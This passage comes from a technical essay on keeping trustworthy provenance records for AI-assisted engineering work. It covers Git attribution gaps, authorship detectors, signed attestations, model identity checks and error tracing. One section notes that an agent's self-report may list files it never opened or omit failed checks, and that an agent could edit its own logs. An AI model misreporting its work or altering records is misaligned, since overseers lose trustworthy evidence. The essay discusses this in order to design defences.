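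There are good reasons to leave things that way. Fixed checks like those in Tan's framework work no matter how an artifact was produced. Engineers have always worked from telephone calls, old spreadsheets and memory, and regulators have not asked them to record it all. A rule that named today's AI tools would soon be out of date. One that applied only to AI contributions would also give engineers a reason to hide them, as some Linux contributors apparently did.

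One objection is that verification is less independent than it looks. DO-178C requires some checks on more critical software to be independent, which usually means that someone other than the developer does them. Two engineers could meet this requirement while relying on the same model. Koch and Wellbrock's test-writing agent sees only the requirements, so it can't copy a coding error into the tests. But an error in requirement R-12 would carry over into both the code and the tests. Their second cycle also used one model throughout, so its agents could have misunderstood a correct requirement in the same way.

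Using different models may not solve this. Tan cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who compared more than 350 language models and found that the larger, more accurate ones made strongly correlated errors, even across providers. Human review does not fully compensate either, because experts as well as novices are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Say a model gets one requirement in 100 wrong, and an independent checker misses one error in 20. The share of requirements with an undetected error is then

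0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000

If the checker is a similar model that misses half of the first model's errors, the share is

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one in 200

The paperwork could look the same in both cases, with one draft, one check and one approval. An assessor who doesn't know which models the engineers used can't tell which calculation applies.

This argument is strongest for requirements, which tests and audits usually take as given. It is weaker for a CAD file that a well-tested program measures against a drawing, since that program does not share the model's blind spots. A duty to keep every transcript would therefore be excessive. A better rule would extend the tool lists that DO-178C and ISO 26262 already require to record, for each safety-related requirement, the model that drafted it, any model that checked it and the exact source document. The firm could keep the prompts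 in its archive, and an assessor could still see when the same model had drafted and checked a requirement.

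## How much AI work goes unrecorded, and can it be identified afterwards?

A rule that a firm must state which model drafted a requirement works only if the firm knows which requirements came from a model. In most projects, nobody can check how often the records are right, because nobody knows for certain which parts models wrote. A mathematics project from 2026 is an exception, since models wrote everything in it.

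Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, describe how AI agents produced a computer-checked proof of a theorem in quantum complexity theory, on which a larger result called MIP\* = RE depends. The agents worked in Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a proof, and the finished library has 126,367 lines. People set the goals, settled disagreements with the published proof and audited the result, but models wrote all 2,778 commits. The Git history gives a different impression:

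| How the commit identifies its author | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Account named after an agent | 464 | 16.7% |
| Person's account, with a trailer naming an agent | 324 | 11.7% |
| Person's account, no mention of an agent | 1,990 | 71.6% |

Only 788 commits, or 28.4 per cent, show any sign of an agent. An auditor who searched for agents' names would miss about seven commits in ten, none of which is human work.

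In the project's early days, the agents' commits went out under the researchers' names, though nobody was trying to hide anything. The agents ran in terminals on the researchers' own computers, where Git already had the owner's name and credentials, and the team set up agent accounts and trailers only later. The same thing happened in code review, where 782 of the 790 replies to line-by-line comments came from personal accounts even though agents wrote them.

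The team also kept logs of model use, covering about 30 billion tokens. Roughly 2 per cent of those tokens have no model name and about a fifth have no date. Even perfect totals would not link a session to a particular commit.

The 28.4 per cent figure comes from one project, and a firm that configured its agents properly from the start would do much better. But the cause is a Git default that would also affect the bracket's designers.

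### Counting disclosures

Studies of public repositories rarely start with known authorship, so their results depend heavily on how they choose a sample. Kraishan (2025), in *The AI Attribution Paradox*, collected 14,300 commits from 2023 to 2025, mainly by searching GitHub for messages with words such as "copilot", "chatgpt" and "claude". Of these commits, 29.5 per cent explicitly credited the tool, as in "generated by Copilot", and another 64.8 per cent only mentioned one. Kraishan concludes that AI use is widespread, because 95.2 per cent of the commits refer to it, and that developers are strategically vague about it.

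The sample can't support either conclusion. The 95.2 per cent mostly reflects the search, which returns only commits that name AI tools. Many of the commits that only mention a tool, such as "Adding Copilot support", are about software that works with the tool, and a person may have written all of the code.

A sample of commits found by searching for mentions of AI also can't show how often developers leave its use unmentioned. Suppose models wrote 1,000 commits and developers mentioned AI in 100 of them. The search would find 100 commits. If models had written 10,000 commits and developers had still mentioned AI in only 100, the search would also find 100, even though the share that didn't mention AI would have risen from 90 to 99 per cent.

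Kraishan found explicit credit in 80.5 per cent of the commits that named Claude and 9.0 per cent of those that named Copilot. Default settings seem a simpler explanation than Kraishan's suggestion that the tools have different cultures, because Claude Code adds a trailer crediting Claude unless the user changes the setting. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that the default for crediting Copilot in VS Code changed in three consecutive releases. A rise in disclosure may therefore show only that a vendor changed a default.

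*Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (Parreira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) avoided the selection problem by starting with every student repository from one design course at Cornell Tech, whether or not it mentioned AI. The study covered 203 repositories and 23,065 commits from autumn 2022, 2023 and 2025. The course allowed students to use AI and required them to disclose it. Among active repositories in 2025, 66 per cent named an AI tool in their description files, up from 36 per cent in 2023, and 42 per cent credited a tool with a specific piece of work, up from 23 per cent. No commit in any year had a trailer from a coding agent.

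This sample does include students who didn't mention AI, but it doesn't separate those who used it without saying so from those who never used it. Interviews with the 2023 class suggest that many students left out AI use, since every group the researchers interviewed had used generative AI, mostly more than they disclosed. The 66 per cent may also overstate disclosure, because the search terms included models and libraries that students built into their devices, and a student can build a language model into a device without using it to help with the work.

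Open-source projects appear to disclose much less. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) covers this year's pull requests, or proposed changes, in 19 scientific projects. The median disclosure rate was 0.43 per cent among the eleven quantum-computing projects and 4.56 per cent among the other eight. All eight of the others ask for disclosure, while only three of the quantum projects do. One person's habits can also largely determine a project's rate. In one project, 1,145 of the 2026 commits, or half, carried a disclosure, and a single maintainer made 1,107 of them.

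Even disclosed work is easy to miss. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories. By combining several methods, they found 850,157 commits from Claude Code up to autumn 2025. Searching only for Claude Code's own account would have found 28,154, or 3.3 per cent. They found only 843 commits from OpenAI's Codex, although a separate dataset lists 814,522 of its pull requests, because teams usually squash Codex's work when they accept it, which removes the agent's name. Khosravani and Mockus treat their totals as lower bounds, since they can't count agents that left no trace.

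### Recognising agents by their style

Because labels are so often missing, a firm might want to identify AI work from the work itself. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established repositories. They identified the commits of five agents (Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules) by account names and trailers. After filtering out ordinary bots, they counted commits without a recognised AI signature as human.

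The researchers then masked the signatures by deleting lines that credited an agent or linked to its website and replacing any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They trained the detectors on some repositories and tested them on commits from others, all made between June 2025 and August 2026.

The main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best result on the full test set was 0.859, from TF-IDF, a simple method that weighs how often words occur. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, reached 0.792 using 32 features such as message length. On a smaller sample, GPT-6 Sol reached 0.802 when given sixteen labelled examples.

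Most of the signal came from the commit message. In a typical repository, the median message was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for a person. TF-IDF's AUC fell to 0.716 when it was given only the changed code. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits with human ones of similar size from the same repository, language and month, XGBoost's AUC dropped from 0.786 to 0.543, barely better than guessing. An engineer who told the agent to keep its messages short might therefore unintentionally remove much of the evidence.

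*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) found the same pattern in pull requests. It measured detection by F1 score, which combines the share of agent work a detector finds with the share of its flags that are right. The written description alone gave an F1 of 0.85, the code alone 0.65, and all the evidence together 0.89.

Given these results, AI authorship would probably be hard to detect in the bracket's other artifacts. R-12 is a single short sentence in a fixed form, and a STEP file holds coordinates instead of prose, so neither has much style to recognise.

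### Why most of the alarms are false

Agents had made only 5.9 per cent of the commits in the test, and at that share most of the best detector's flags were wrong, despite its AUC of 0.859. It flagged about half of the agent commits (a recall of 0.497), and only a third of the commits it flagged came from agents (a precision of 0.332).

The two figures imply that it also flagged about 6.3 per cent of the human commits. For 10,000 commits in the same proportions, the counts are:

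| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 293 | 297 | 590 |
| Human | 590 | 8,820 | 9,410 |
| Total | 883 | 9,117 | 10,000 |

A 6.3 per cent error rate is small, but it applies to a group sixteen times as large as the agents'. It produces 590 false alarms, twice the number of correct flags:

293 ÷ 883 ≈ 0.33

In general, if *s* is the agents' share of the commits, *r* the proportion of agent commits the detector flags and *f* the proportion of human ones it flags, then

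precision = *rs* ÷ (*rs* + *f*(1 − *s*))

If agent and human commits were equally common, the same detector would have a precision of 0.497 ÷ (0.497 + 0.063), or about 89 per cent. Ghaleb's 0.89 comes from a similarly balanced sample, so it doesn't show how the method would perform where agent commits are rare.

Some of the 590 commits counted as false alarms may have involved AI, because commits were labelled "human" if they had no recognised signature. Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI in 334 of 6,618 pull requests (5.0 per cent) that a widely used dataset labels as human. Horikawa and colleagues can't tell which way such errors bias their results. They also point out that masking signatures is not the same as studying people who chose to leave them out.

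A firm that uses AI for most of its work faces the reverse problem. If agents made 6,000 of its 10,000 commits and the detector's error rates stayed the same, the detector would flag 2,982 agent commits and about 250 human ones, a precision of 92 per cent. But it would also pass 3,018 agent commits and about 3,750 human ones, so 45 per cent of the unflagged commits would be AI work.

Detectors are better suited to estimating totals. If a fraction *q* of all commits is flagged, the agents' share is

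*s* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

In the first example, *q* is 0.0883 and the formula gives back 5.9 per cent, even though two flags in three were wrong. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a classifier to study adoption on this larger scale and estimated that AI wrote over 30 per cent of the Python functions from US developers on GitHub by the end of 2024. A firm could use such an estimate to check whether its records miss a lot of AI work, but it wouldn't learn which artifacts to correct.

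The formula also depends on error rates, which can change. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of the training data, TF-IDF's AUC on its commits was 0.524, close to chance. XGBoost's AUC was higher, at 0.702, but with a threshold chosen on the other agents it flagged only 0.5 per cent of Claude Code's commits. If a firm adopted a new agent, its estimate of AI work could fall while the real amount rose.

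Performance also changed over time. An XGBoost detector trained only on data from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. During the dip, fewer of Copilot's commits contained its usual template text, so the detector had probably learned to recognize that text more than Copilot's code. People's commit messages have also grown longer since 2021, which narrows the main difference between human and AI commits.

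Detectors that examine code directly have similar weaknesses. Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, reports that two dedicated detectors were 50 per cent accurate because they labelled almost every sample AI-generated. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) found that the false-alarm rate for the worst-affected programming language was about ten times the overall rate, and that flags on single lines or blocks were much less reliable than verdicts on whole files. An investigator who wants to know whether AI wrote a faulty line would need the line-level result.

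### Treating unlabelled work as unknown

An auditor should therefore record an unlabelled artifact as "origin unknown" instead of assuming that a person made it. If the firm learned that a model tended to swap digits, rechecking only the requirements labelled as AI contributions would miss R-12, which went into Git under an engineer's name. The firm also has to recheck requirements of unknown origin, starting with those that affect safety.

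For new work, a firm can require contributors to say whether they used AI, so that a blank answer means the form is incomplete and isn't mistaken for a claim of human authorship. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes an open-source project, picoclaw, that makes every contributor choose between "fully AI-generated", "mostly AI-generated" and "mostly human-written". "Mostly human-written" also covers work done without any AI, which a firm would do better to list separately. Gleixner's half-joking "Not-assisted-by" tag for the Linux kernel would have marked such work.

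The firm should also give each agent its own Git identity before the first session, which would have prevented most of the gap in the Lean project. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that projects check for the disclosure automatically, and that toolmakers put it in signed data that survives a squash. An automatic check can confirm that the field is filled in, but not that the entry is true.

The firm can't repair its older records this way. It can rule out AI agents for work reliably dated to before they existed, and it may be able to match sessions to commits where transcripts survive. For the rest, a detector can help reviewers choose which files to look at first, but only modestly. In Horikawa and colleagues' test, reviewing the 1 per cent of commits that XGBoost scored highest would have found about 5 per cent of the agents' work, and two-thirds of those commits were labelled human.

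## What prevents a record from being false or altered?

Even a complete record can be wrong. Suppose the record for the bracket's CAD file, `bracket.step`, names GPT-6 Sol as the model that built the part on 28 September 2026. That record could mislead an auditor in four ways.

| Failure | Example | Main defence | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record was never true | An engineer enters an AI-built part as their own work | A separate service observes the session and writes the record | It sees only the work that passes through it |
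| Someone changed it later | A manager backdates the approval after an accident | A signature and an append-only log | Somebody has to watch the log |
| It belongs to another artifact | Revision C arrives with the record for revision B | The record contains the file's content hash | A new export of the same shape won't match |
| It names a model that did not do the work | The provider sent the request to a different model | The firm runs the model itself and checks the weights | Users of hosted models can't do this |

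### Unverified names in Git

Ordinary Git history gives little protection against false entries, because the author field is free text and Git does not check it. A developer can add a digital signature using a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026) found signatures on 17.59 per cent of the 5.87 billion commits in World of Code, a research archive of public repositories.

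Most of these signatures do not identify a person. Of 62.6 million authors, 49.0 per cent had no signed commit, 50.3 per cent had only commits signed with a platform's key, and 0.74 per cent had a personal key. GitHub signs the edits and merges that people make on its website, and one of its keys has signed commits by 30.4 million authors. Such a signature shows that the commit went through GitHub, but the name on the commit is only as reliable as the account used to make it.

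Even a signature made with a personal key may not show who did the work. Git can sign every commit automatically, so an agent on an engineer's laptop may sign with the engineer's key. If the researchers on the Lean project had turned on automatic signing, many of their agents' unlabelled commits would have carried valid personal signatures. This would have made the history look more trustworthy without making it more accurate.

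Searching for agents' names can mistake people for agents, since some agents share names with people. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, looked for signs of coding agents in the commits behind GitHub's security advisories. They found 498 advisories with apparent signs but excluded 29 because of shared names.

### Signing the bracket file

A firm can keep a more reliable record by using an attestation, a signed statement that a named process produced an artifact with a given content hash. Three open projects support this. In-toto defines the statement's format, Sigstore provides the signature and a public log, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets rules for the system that writes the statement. All three come from software security, but they work on any file.

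The firm's design server first computes the hash of `bracket.step`. It then writes a statement in the format of in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, which in simplified form might look like this:

```
subject         bracket.step, SHA-256 9f2c41...
predicate type  design-session provenance
predicate       recorded by: design-server
                requested model: gpt-6-sol
                input: R-12 revision A, SHA-256 70be15...
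                script: bracket.py, SHA-256 c8d903...
                time: 28 September 2026, 14:10 to 14:31
```

The subject is the file, the predicate is the claim the server records about it, and the predicate type specifies how software should read that claim. In-toto matches a statement to a file only by hash, so renaming the file doesn't break the match, and a statement about revision B cannot match revision C. However, even a fresh export of an unchanged part doesn't match the existing statement and so has no attestation.

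Next, the server signs the statement. If it uses a traditional long-lived key, anyone who steals the key can sign anything, and Red Hat's *Who really built that?* notes that every artifact signed with that key then becomes suspect. Sigstore's *Overview* describes a way to avoid long-lived keys. The server creates a new pair of keys and proves its identity with a token from a login service. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties the public key to that identity. The server signs the statement and then discards the private key.

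The server then publishes the file's hash, the signature and the certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's log. Rekor is append-only, meaning that its operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without detection. It achieves this with a Merkle tree, a structure that combines the hashes of all the entries into a single hash, called the root. For a log with four entries whose hashes are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and a hash function *H*, the root is

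root = *H*(*H*(*a*, *b*), *H*(*c*, *d*))

If someone alters the third entry, *c* and the root both change, so anyone who saved the old root can see that the log's history has changed. The structure also makes it easy to prove that an entry is in the log. For the third entry, the operator supplies *d* and *H*(*a*, *b*), and the auditor recomputes the root from these and *c*. In a log of a million entries, the operator has to supply only about twenty hashes.

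Finally, the customer who receives `bracket.step` verifies the attestation. Their software recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the hash in the attestation's subject. It checks the signature with the public key, confirms that the certificate comes from Fulcio and names the firm's design server, and checks that the log contains the entry. It must also confirm that the attestation was signed while the certificate was valid. According to NVIDIA, entries in the current version of the log, Rekor v2, have no timestamp of their own, so the signer needs one from a separate timestamping service.

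SLSA also calls for checking the record against what the customer expected. The system that made the record should be on a list of trusted systems, and the process and its settings should match those agreed in advance. An attestation from an engineer's laptop might have a valid signature and still fail this check.

### Keeping watch on the log

Someone who steals the design server's login could obtain a valid certificate and sign a false record. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the theft would leave a trace in the public logs, but the owner of the identity has to look for it. Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions* says Purdue University monitors whether Rekor remains append-only. Purdue can't know which signatures the firm meant to make, so the firm should compare the log with its own list of sessions. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* announced that the new version has built-in witnessing,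 in which other parties confirm the state of the log. This makes it harder for the operator to show different histories to different people.

A manufacturer may not want its work in a public log. The log wouldn't contain the bracket's shape, but the certificate would show who signed, and the entries would show how often. GitHub's *Introducing Artifact Attestations* (2024) describes a private log for private repositories, but fewer outsiders watch it. If the firm runs its own log, it could send the latest root to its customer every month, which would prevent it from later rewriting earlier entries unnoticed.

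### A signature does not make a statement true

A signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since. The firm could sign requirement R-12, publish the attestation and verify it every year, and R-12 would still require 4.5 kN instead of 5.4 kN. The attestation for `bracket.step` would be accurate, because the session did use revision A of R-12. That record would help an investigator find the error, but the customer's verification software would report no problem.

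A provenance record may also be false from the start. If an engineer signs a record that describes an AI-designed part as hand-drawn, the signature protects that description from alteration just as it would a true one, though it does identify the person or system accountable for it. The record's original accuracy depends on who wrote it and how they got their information.

### Who should write the record?

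The easiest way to create a record is to have the agent write it, but that record may be false. At the end of each session, the agent can list the files it read, the steps it took and its reasons. A log of tool calls may not include those reasons. But the agent generates this account as it does any other text, so it may list a file it never opened or leave out a check that failed. Relying on the account also makes the agent the only source of evidence about its own work.

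The software that runs the model is a better source. Claude Code's transcripts and Git AI's checkpoints record the tool calls themselves, so a mistake in the agent's description doesn't affect these records. But this software often runs on the engineer's machine under the engineer's account, so the engineer can edit the log. The agent may be able to edit it too, if it has permission to edit files there.

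The strongest arrangement is a separate service that receives each event as it happens and that neither the agent nor its user can write to. A mistaken or dishonest agent can still do bad work, but it can't change the record afterwards. For the same reason, companies don't let the person who makes payments also keep the books.

A software build turns source code into a finished program, and SLSA defines levels that make a build's provenance progressively harder to forge. According to SLSA's *Build*, Level 1 requires only that provenance exists, and such provenance is "trivial to bypass or forge". At Level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the provenance. At Level 3, the user's own build steps can't reach the signing key, and the platform must generate or verify nearly every field itself.

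The main exception is the hash of the output, which the user's steps may supply. This is a smaller gap than it seems, because a build could always copy in a finished file and present it as its output. Valid provenance can therefore show that `bracket.step` came out of a session, but not that the session designed it.

SLSA has no level for AI sessions, but a firm could apply the same principle to both halves of the CAD work. A clean server could run `bracket.py`, export the STEP file and sign the result, which is close to an ordinary build. A separate service would need to record the conversation in which the model wrote the script. *AIBoMGen* (2026) applies the principle to model training. Its platform observes each training run as a neutral third party and records the data, settings, software environment and outputs, instead of relying on the developer's report. It hashes these and links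 them in an in-toto attestation.

A separate service still can't record a conversation on an engineer's phone, or tell whether the person who approved R-12 opened the load document. Everyone also has to trust the people who run it. SLSA states that Level 3 does not cover a malicious insider at the build platform. It cites the attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which intruders compromised the build platform and inserted malicious code during each build. The firm should therefore keep copies of the log's roots elsewhere and have someone outside the design team administer the service.

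### Azarang's check of 30 repositories

A project can announce that it signs its releases without providing anything an outsider can check. None of the 20 platforms for building and releasing software in Azarang's survey creates provenance records by default, so a project has to switch them on. In the same paper, Azarang compared what the automated workflows of 30 public GitHub repositories declared with what their releases contained. Fifteen were chosen because they had adopted attestation tools, and the other fifteen came from a list of popular projects.

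Azarang saved GitHub's responses for each repository and had them graded twice, the second time without access to the first grading. To pass, an adopter needed content hashes for its release files, and GitHub had to return an attestation for them. The two grades matched exactly for only 19 of the 30 repositories, but the same five adopters passed both times.

Nine of the remaining ten looked at first like failures. An outside check then showed that many of the repositories' GitHub releases contain no built files, only the source archives that GitHub generates automatically and does not hash. The finished programs go to package registries, which the study did not examine. A missing attestation on these release pages was therefore not evidence of failure, since there was no built file for it to describe.

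Azarang added a dated rule that such cases count as undetermined and kept the earlier grades on file. The rule moved seven adopters out of the failures. One more was already undetermined, which makes eight:

| Result for the 15 adopters | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Attestations found, as declared | 5 |
| Files with hashes, but no attestation found | 2 |
| Undetermined | 8 |

Five out of seven is an encouraging rate for the projects an outsider could check, but the sample is tiny. Counting the other ten adopters as failures would be wrong, because eight of them may have good attestations that an outsider couldn't see. Azarang's rule seems justified, even though he made it after seeing the grades, which is normally a reason for suspicion. It replaced an unsupported claim with an admission of ignorance, and it was applied to both groups.

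The bracket's customer could easily have the same problem. If the firm emails `bracket.step` but leaves the attestation on an internal server, the customer can't verify the file's provenance. SLSA recommends that producers publish provenance with the artifact and that nobody overwrite the provenance later.

### OpenFab's approval gate

OpenFab is an experimental open-source project that combines these tools for AI-written code. According to TODO Group, OpenFab turns a user's plain-language request into a specification with criteria a computer can check, then writes or changes the code and runs the checks. If the code passes, OpenFab generates a signed attestation. The resulting record, which the project calls an AI bill of materials, uses in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore and describes what the software contains and how it was made.

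People then have to approve the change. A team can require, for example, two approvals from a group of three, and nobody can merge their own work alone. The approvals become part of the evidence. The agent's operating instructions are kept in a versioned file beside the code, so reviewers can see when someone changes them. The attestations move with the repository, so an auditor can verify them offline even if the firm has changed hosting services.

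This would have made the approvers' names and decisions in the record of R-12 hard to alter, but it would not necessarily have caught the swapped digits. If the request contained 4.5 kN, OpenFab would base its criteria on that figure and the code would pass. If two approvers both found 4.5 kN reasonable, their signatures would add no new evidence. It would help if each approver also recorded the hash of the source document they had consulted.

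### Proving what a transcript contained without publishing it

The firm may need to show a customer that its session logs are genuine without handing over every prompt. Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable AI for Science*, demonstrate one method on an AI-assisted literature review. They release the model's settings and workflow structure, but replace the transcripts and timestamps with hashes. They also suggest different levels of access, so a reviewer might see only a summary and the hashes, while a trusted auditor might receive redacted logs.

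In September, the firm could give the customer the hash of the bracket's drafting transcript and keep the transcript itself. If a dispute arose two years later, an independent auditor could read the transcript under a confidentiality agreement and compute its hash. If it matched the customer's copy, that would show that the firm had not edited the text since September.

Binkyte and colleagues warn that somebody could alter the logs afterwards to misrepresent how AI was used. If the firm discloses the hash only after the dispute begins, it could have edited the transcript first and hashed the new version. The customer therefore needs the hash, or an entry in a log, before anyone has a reason to change the text. The firm could also hash each message separately, so that an auditor can check the visible messages in a redacted log.

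People can also guess short messages from their hashes. Suppose a hashed message reads "The bracket shall carry a load of 4.5 kN". Someone who knows the wording but not the number can hash all 100 versions from 0.0 to 9.9 and see which one matches. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random string to each message before hashing it and storing the string with the transcript.

A hash also proves nothing about sessions that the firm never logged. If the recording service numbers sessions in order, a gap in the numbers will at least show that one is missing.

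### Which model answered?

A firm can protect every part of the record and still have the wrong model named in it. A hosted model's response normally includes a model name, which the recording service copies, but the firm has to trust the provider that the name is correct.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, looked for a way around this at nine companies that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They searched documentation, archived pages and the data that the services return:

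| What the company provides | Companies (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Dated or versioned model names | 9 |
| Documentation of names that stay fixed to one version | 5 |
| A list showing which version each general name refers to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to match the model served to the one tested | 0 |

Only Anthropic names the version it tested, and only in part, because some of the results in its report come from other internal versions. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 uses the names gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but doesn't specify which dated version, such as the gpt-5-2025-08-07 offered to developers, produced the results. A general name can also stay the same while the model changes, as deepseek-chat did through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

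One person scored the companies and a co-author audited the evidence, so some individual scores are open to argument. The finding that no company had a working method is more secure, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples and a single one would have disproved it. It shows only that customers couldn't confirm or rule out that a provider had substituted one model for another, not that any provider had done so.

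The same weights may behave differently on different hosts. Abraham and Bucknall also studied seven companies that host models and found that only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Lower precision saves memory but can change the output. Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters that OpenAI's own service does not have. A record for a hosted session should therefore name the host as well as the model.

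Replicate, another host, comes closest to a solution. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, and customers can still call old versions by their hashes. This fixes the problem of names being reassigned to different versions, but the customer still relies on Replicate to run the version the hash identifies.

The firm could send a fixed set of test prompts every week and look for changes in the answers. This might reveal that something had changed, but not what, and random variation between runs would hide small differences. Contracts may also be an obstacle, because six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses broadly enough to discourage it.

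Running an open model on its own server would give the firm much better evidence. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that signs and verifies model files of any size. The server could check the weights against the publisher's signature before loading them and put their hash in each session's record. For GPT-6 Sol, the firm can record the time, the model name it requested and the model name in the response, and label the name in the response as OpenAI's statement.

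## Can the records trace an error to everything it affected?

Suppose the firm has kept good records, and someone finally checks requirement R-12 against the customer's load document and discovers that the requirement is wrong. The firm now has to find every other error that R-12 caused.

Provenance records contain the links needed to trace an error, such as PROV's "was derived from". These links form a derivation graph, which connects each artifact to the artifacts, prompts and data it was made from. A backward search follows the links from a fault to its source. A forward search starts at a faulty source and collects everything made from it, directly or through other artifacts. The collected artifacts are the suspect set, which somebody has to recheck.

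### Searching the bracket's records

Suppose the project's records contain these links:

| Artifact | Made from |
|---|---|
| AI-written summary | Load document, issue 3 |
| R-12 (load) | Summary |
| R-13 (vibration) | Summary |
| `bracket.py`, the CAD script | R-12 |
| `bracket.step`, the CAD file | `bracket.py` |
| Stress analysis | `bracket.step`, R-12 |
| Load test report | `bracket.step`, R-12 |
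| `control/limits.py`, the control code | R-12 |
| `test_limits.py`, its test | `control/limits.py` |

The forward search takes only a few lines:

```
suspects = empty set
to_do = [R-12]
while to_do is not empty:
    take one item x out of to_do
    for each artifact y made from x:
        if y is not in suspects:
            add y to suspects and to to_do
```

Starting from R-12, the search first adds the CAD script, the stress analysis, the load test report and the control code. From these it reaches the CAD file and the control code's test. The CAD file also leads to the stress analysis and the load test report, but both are already in the set, so the search ends with six suspect items. R-13 isn't one of them, because it shares a source with R-12 but doesn't derive from R-12. If the model had swapped the digits while writing the summary, the search would have to start from the summary,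 and R-13 would need rechecking too.

Some suspect artifacts turn out to be fine. The wall in the CAD file is too thin and the limit in the control code is too low, but `test_limits.py` needs no change if it reads the limit from the control code instead of repeating the number. Once an engineer clears an artifact, anything that was suspect only because of it is cleared as well.

The backward search uses the same steps but follows the links in reverse, as in the earlier trace from the false overload alarm to the load document. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the mistake at the start of such a chain may not be the one that mattered most. The model swapped the digits, but the firm may decide that the decisive error was approving R-12 without opening the load document.

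*AgentTrace* (2026), unrelated to Cursor's Agent Trace format, tested backward search on failed runs of AI agents. Its search over a graph of causes ranked the step that caused the failure first in 94.9 per cent of 550 cases. A language model asked to name the cause from the whole log made 173 errors, and in 82 of them it picked the step where the fault appeared instead of the step that caused it. An investigator would make the same mistake by blaming the control code for the bracket's false alarm. Each case was a single run with a full log, which is easier to trace than a design history spread over months and several programs.

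### Everything one model or prompt produced

Sometimes the faulty source is the model itself. After OpenAI's image bug of September 2026, the firm would need to find every artifact from a session that gave GPT-6 Sol an image before the fix on 25 September. It would filter the records by model, date and inputs, then search forward from each artifact found. If the load document was a scan, R-12 matches the filter. The CAD session of 28 September does not, but the forward search still adds `bracket.step` to the suspect set because it derives from R-12.

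The firm can trace a faulty prompt template the same way. If version 7 of the drafting prompt has a wrong rule for converting loads, the firm can search the records for that version's content hash. It should also search the text of the other versions, since version 8 has a different hash but may contain the same rule.

The filter finds only the sessions whose records name the model, so it would have missed most of the commits in the Lean project.

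*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an experimental system that records agent runs and answers both kinds of query. Its forward search, called a "blast-radius" query, can start from a faulty input or a model version. On a graph of 10 million links, 99 per cent of searches five links deep finished within 45.5 milliseconds. The longest chain in the bracket's table also has five links, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. The test did not measure whether the suspect sets were correct.

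### From a software fix to its cause

The best-studied backward search uses only Git history. Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published it in 2005, and it is known as SZZ after their initials. It starts from a commit that fixes a bug, takes the lines that the fix deleted or changed, and runs `git blame` to find the commits that last touched them. Those commits are suspected of introducing the bug.

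SZZ assumes that the lines a fix removes are the lines that caused the problem. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, give the example of a function that never checks its input. The fix adds a check and deletes nothing, so SZZ has no line to trace. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) calls such cases "ghosts" and also describes the reverse, in which the commit that caused the bug added no lines. Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentSZZ* that 17.47 per cent of the fixes in a Linux kernel dataset delete or change no lines, and that in 7.20 per cent the cause is in a different file, so blame can't find the cause of nearly a quarter of these bugs. SZZ can also wrongly identify a commit as the cause, for example one that only reformatted the line.

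The error in the bracket's control code came from another file. The fix changes 4.5 to 5.4 in `control/limits.py`, and SZZ returns commit 3e91c07, which correctly copied the value from requirement R-12. Finding the actual error requires the link from the code to the requirement, which `git blame` doesn't record.

Linux developers often name the commit that caused a bug when they fix it, so researchers have known answers to test against. On a sample of 200 fixes, Risse and Böhme measured a precision of 0.49 for the original SZZ algorithm (about half the commits it named had caused the bug) and a recall of 0.60 (it found three-fifths of the commits that had), for an F1 score of 0.54. Twenty years of refinements had raised the F1 score to 0.64 by 2025. Risse and Böhme's method reached 0.81 by giving an AI agent the fix and the history of the affected files. The agent turns the fix into short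 search terms, looks for them in the earlier commits and reads what it finds.

These studies test tracing itself, and their results give reason for caution about relying on Git alone. Even the best-scoring method missed or misidentified many causes, although the project's developers keep unusually careful histories.

### Errors that never reach a commit

*Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) uses session transcripts as well as Git history to study a 21,000-line Python program. Claude models wrote the program over several weeks, in 25 sessions and 210 commits. The user gave 678 instructions but wrote none of the code or tests.

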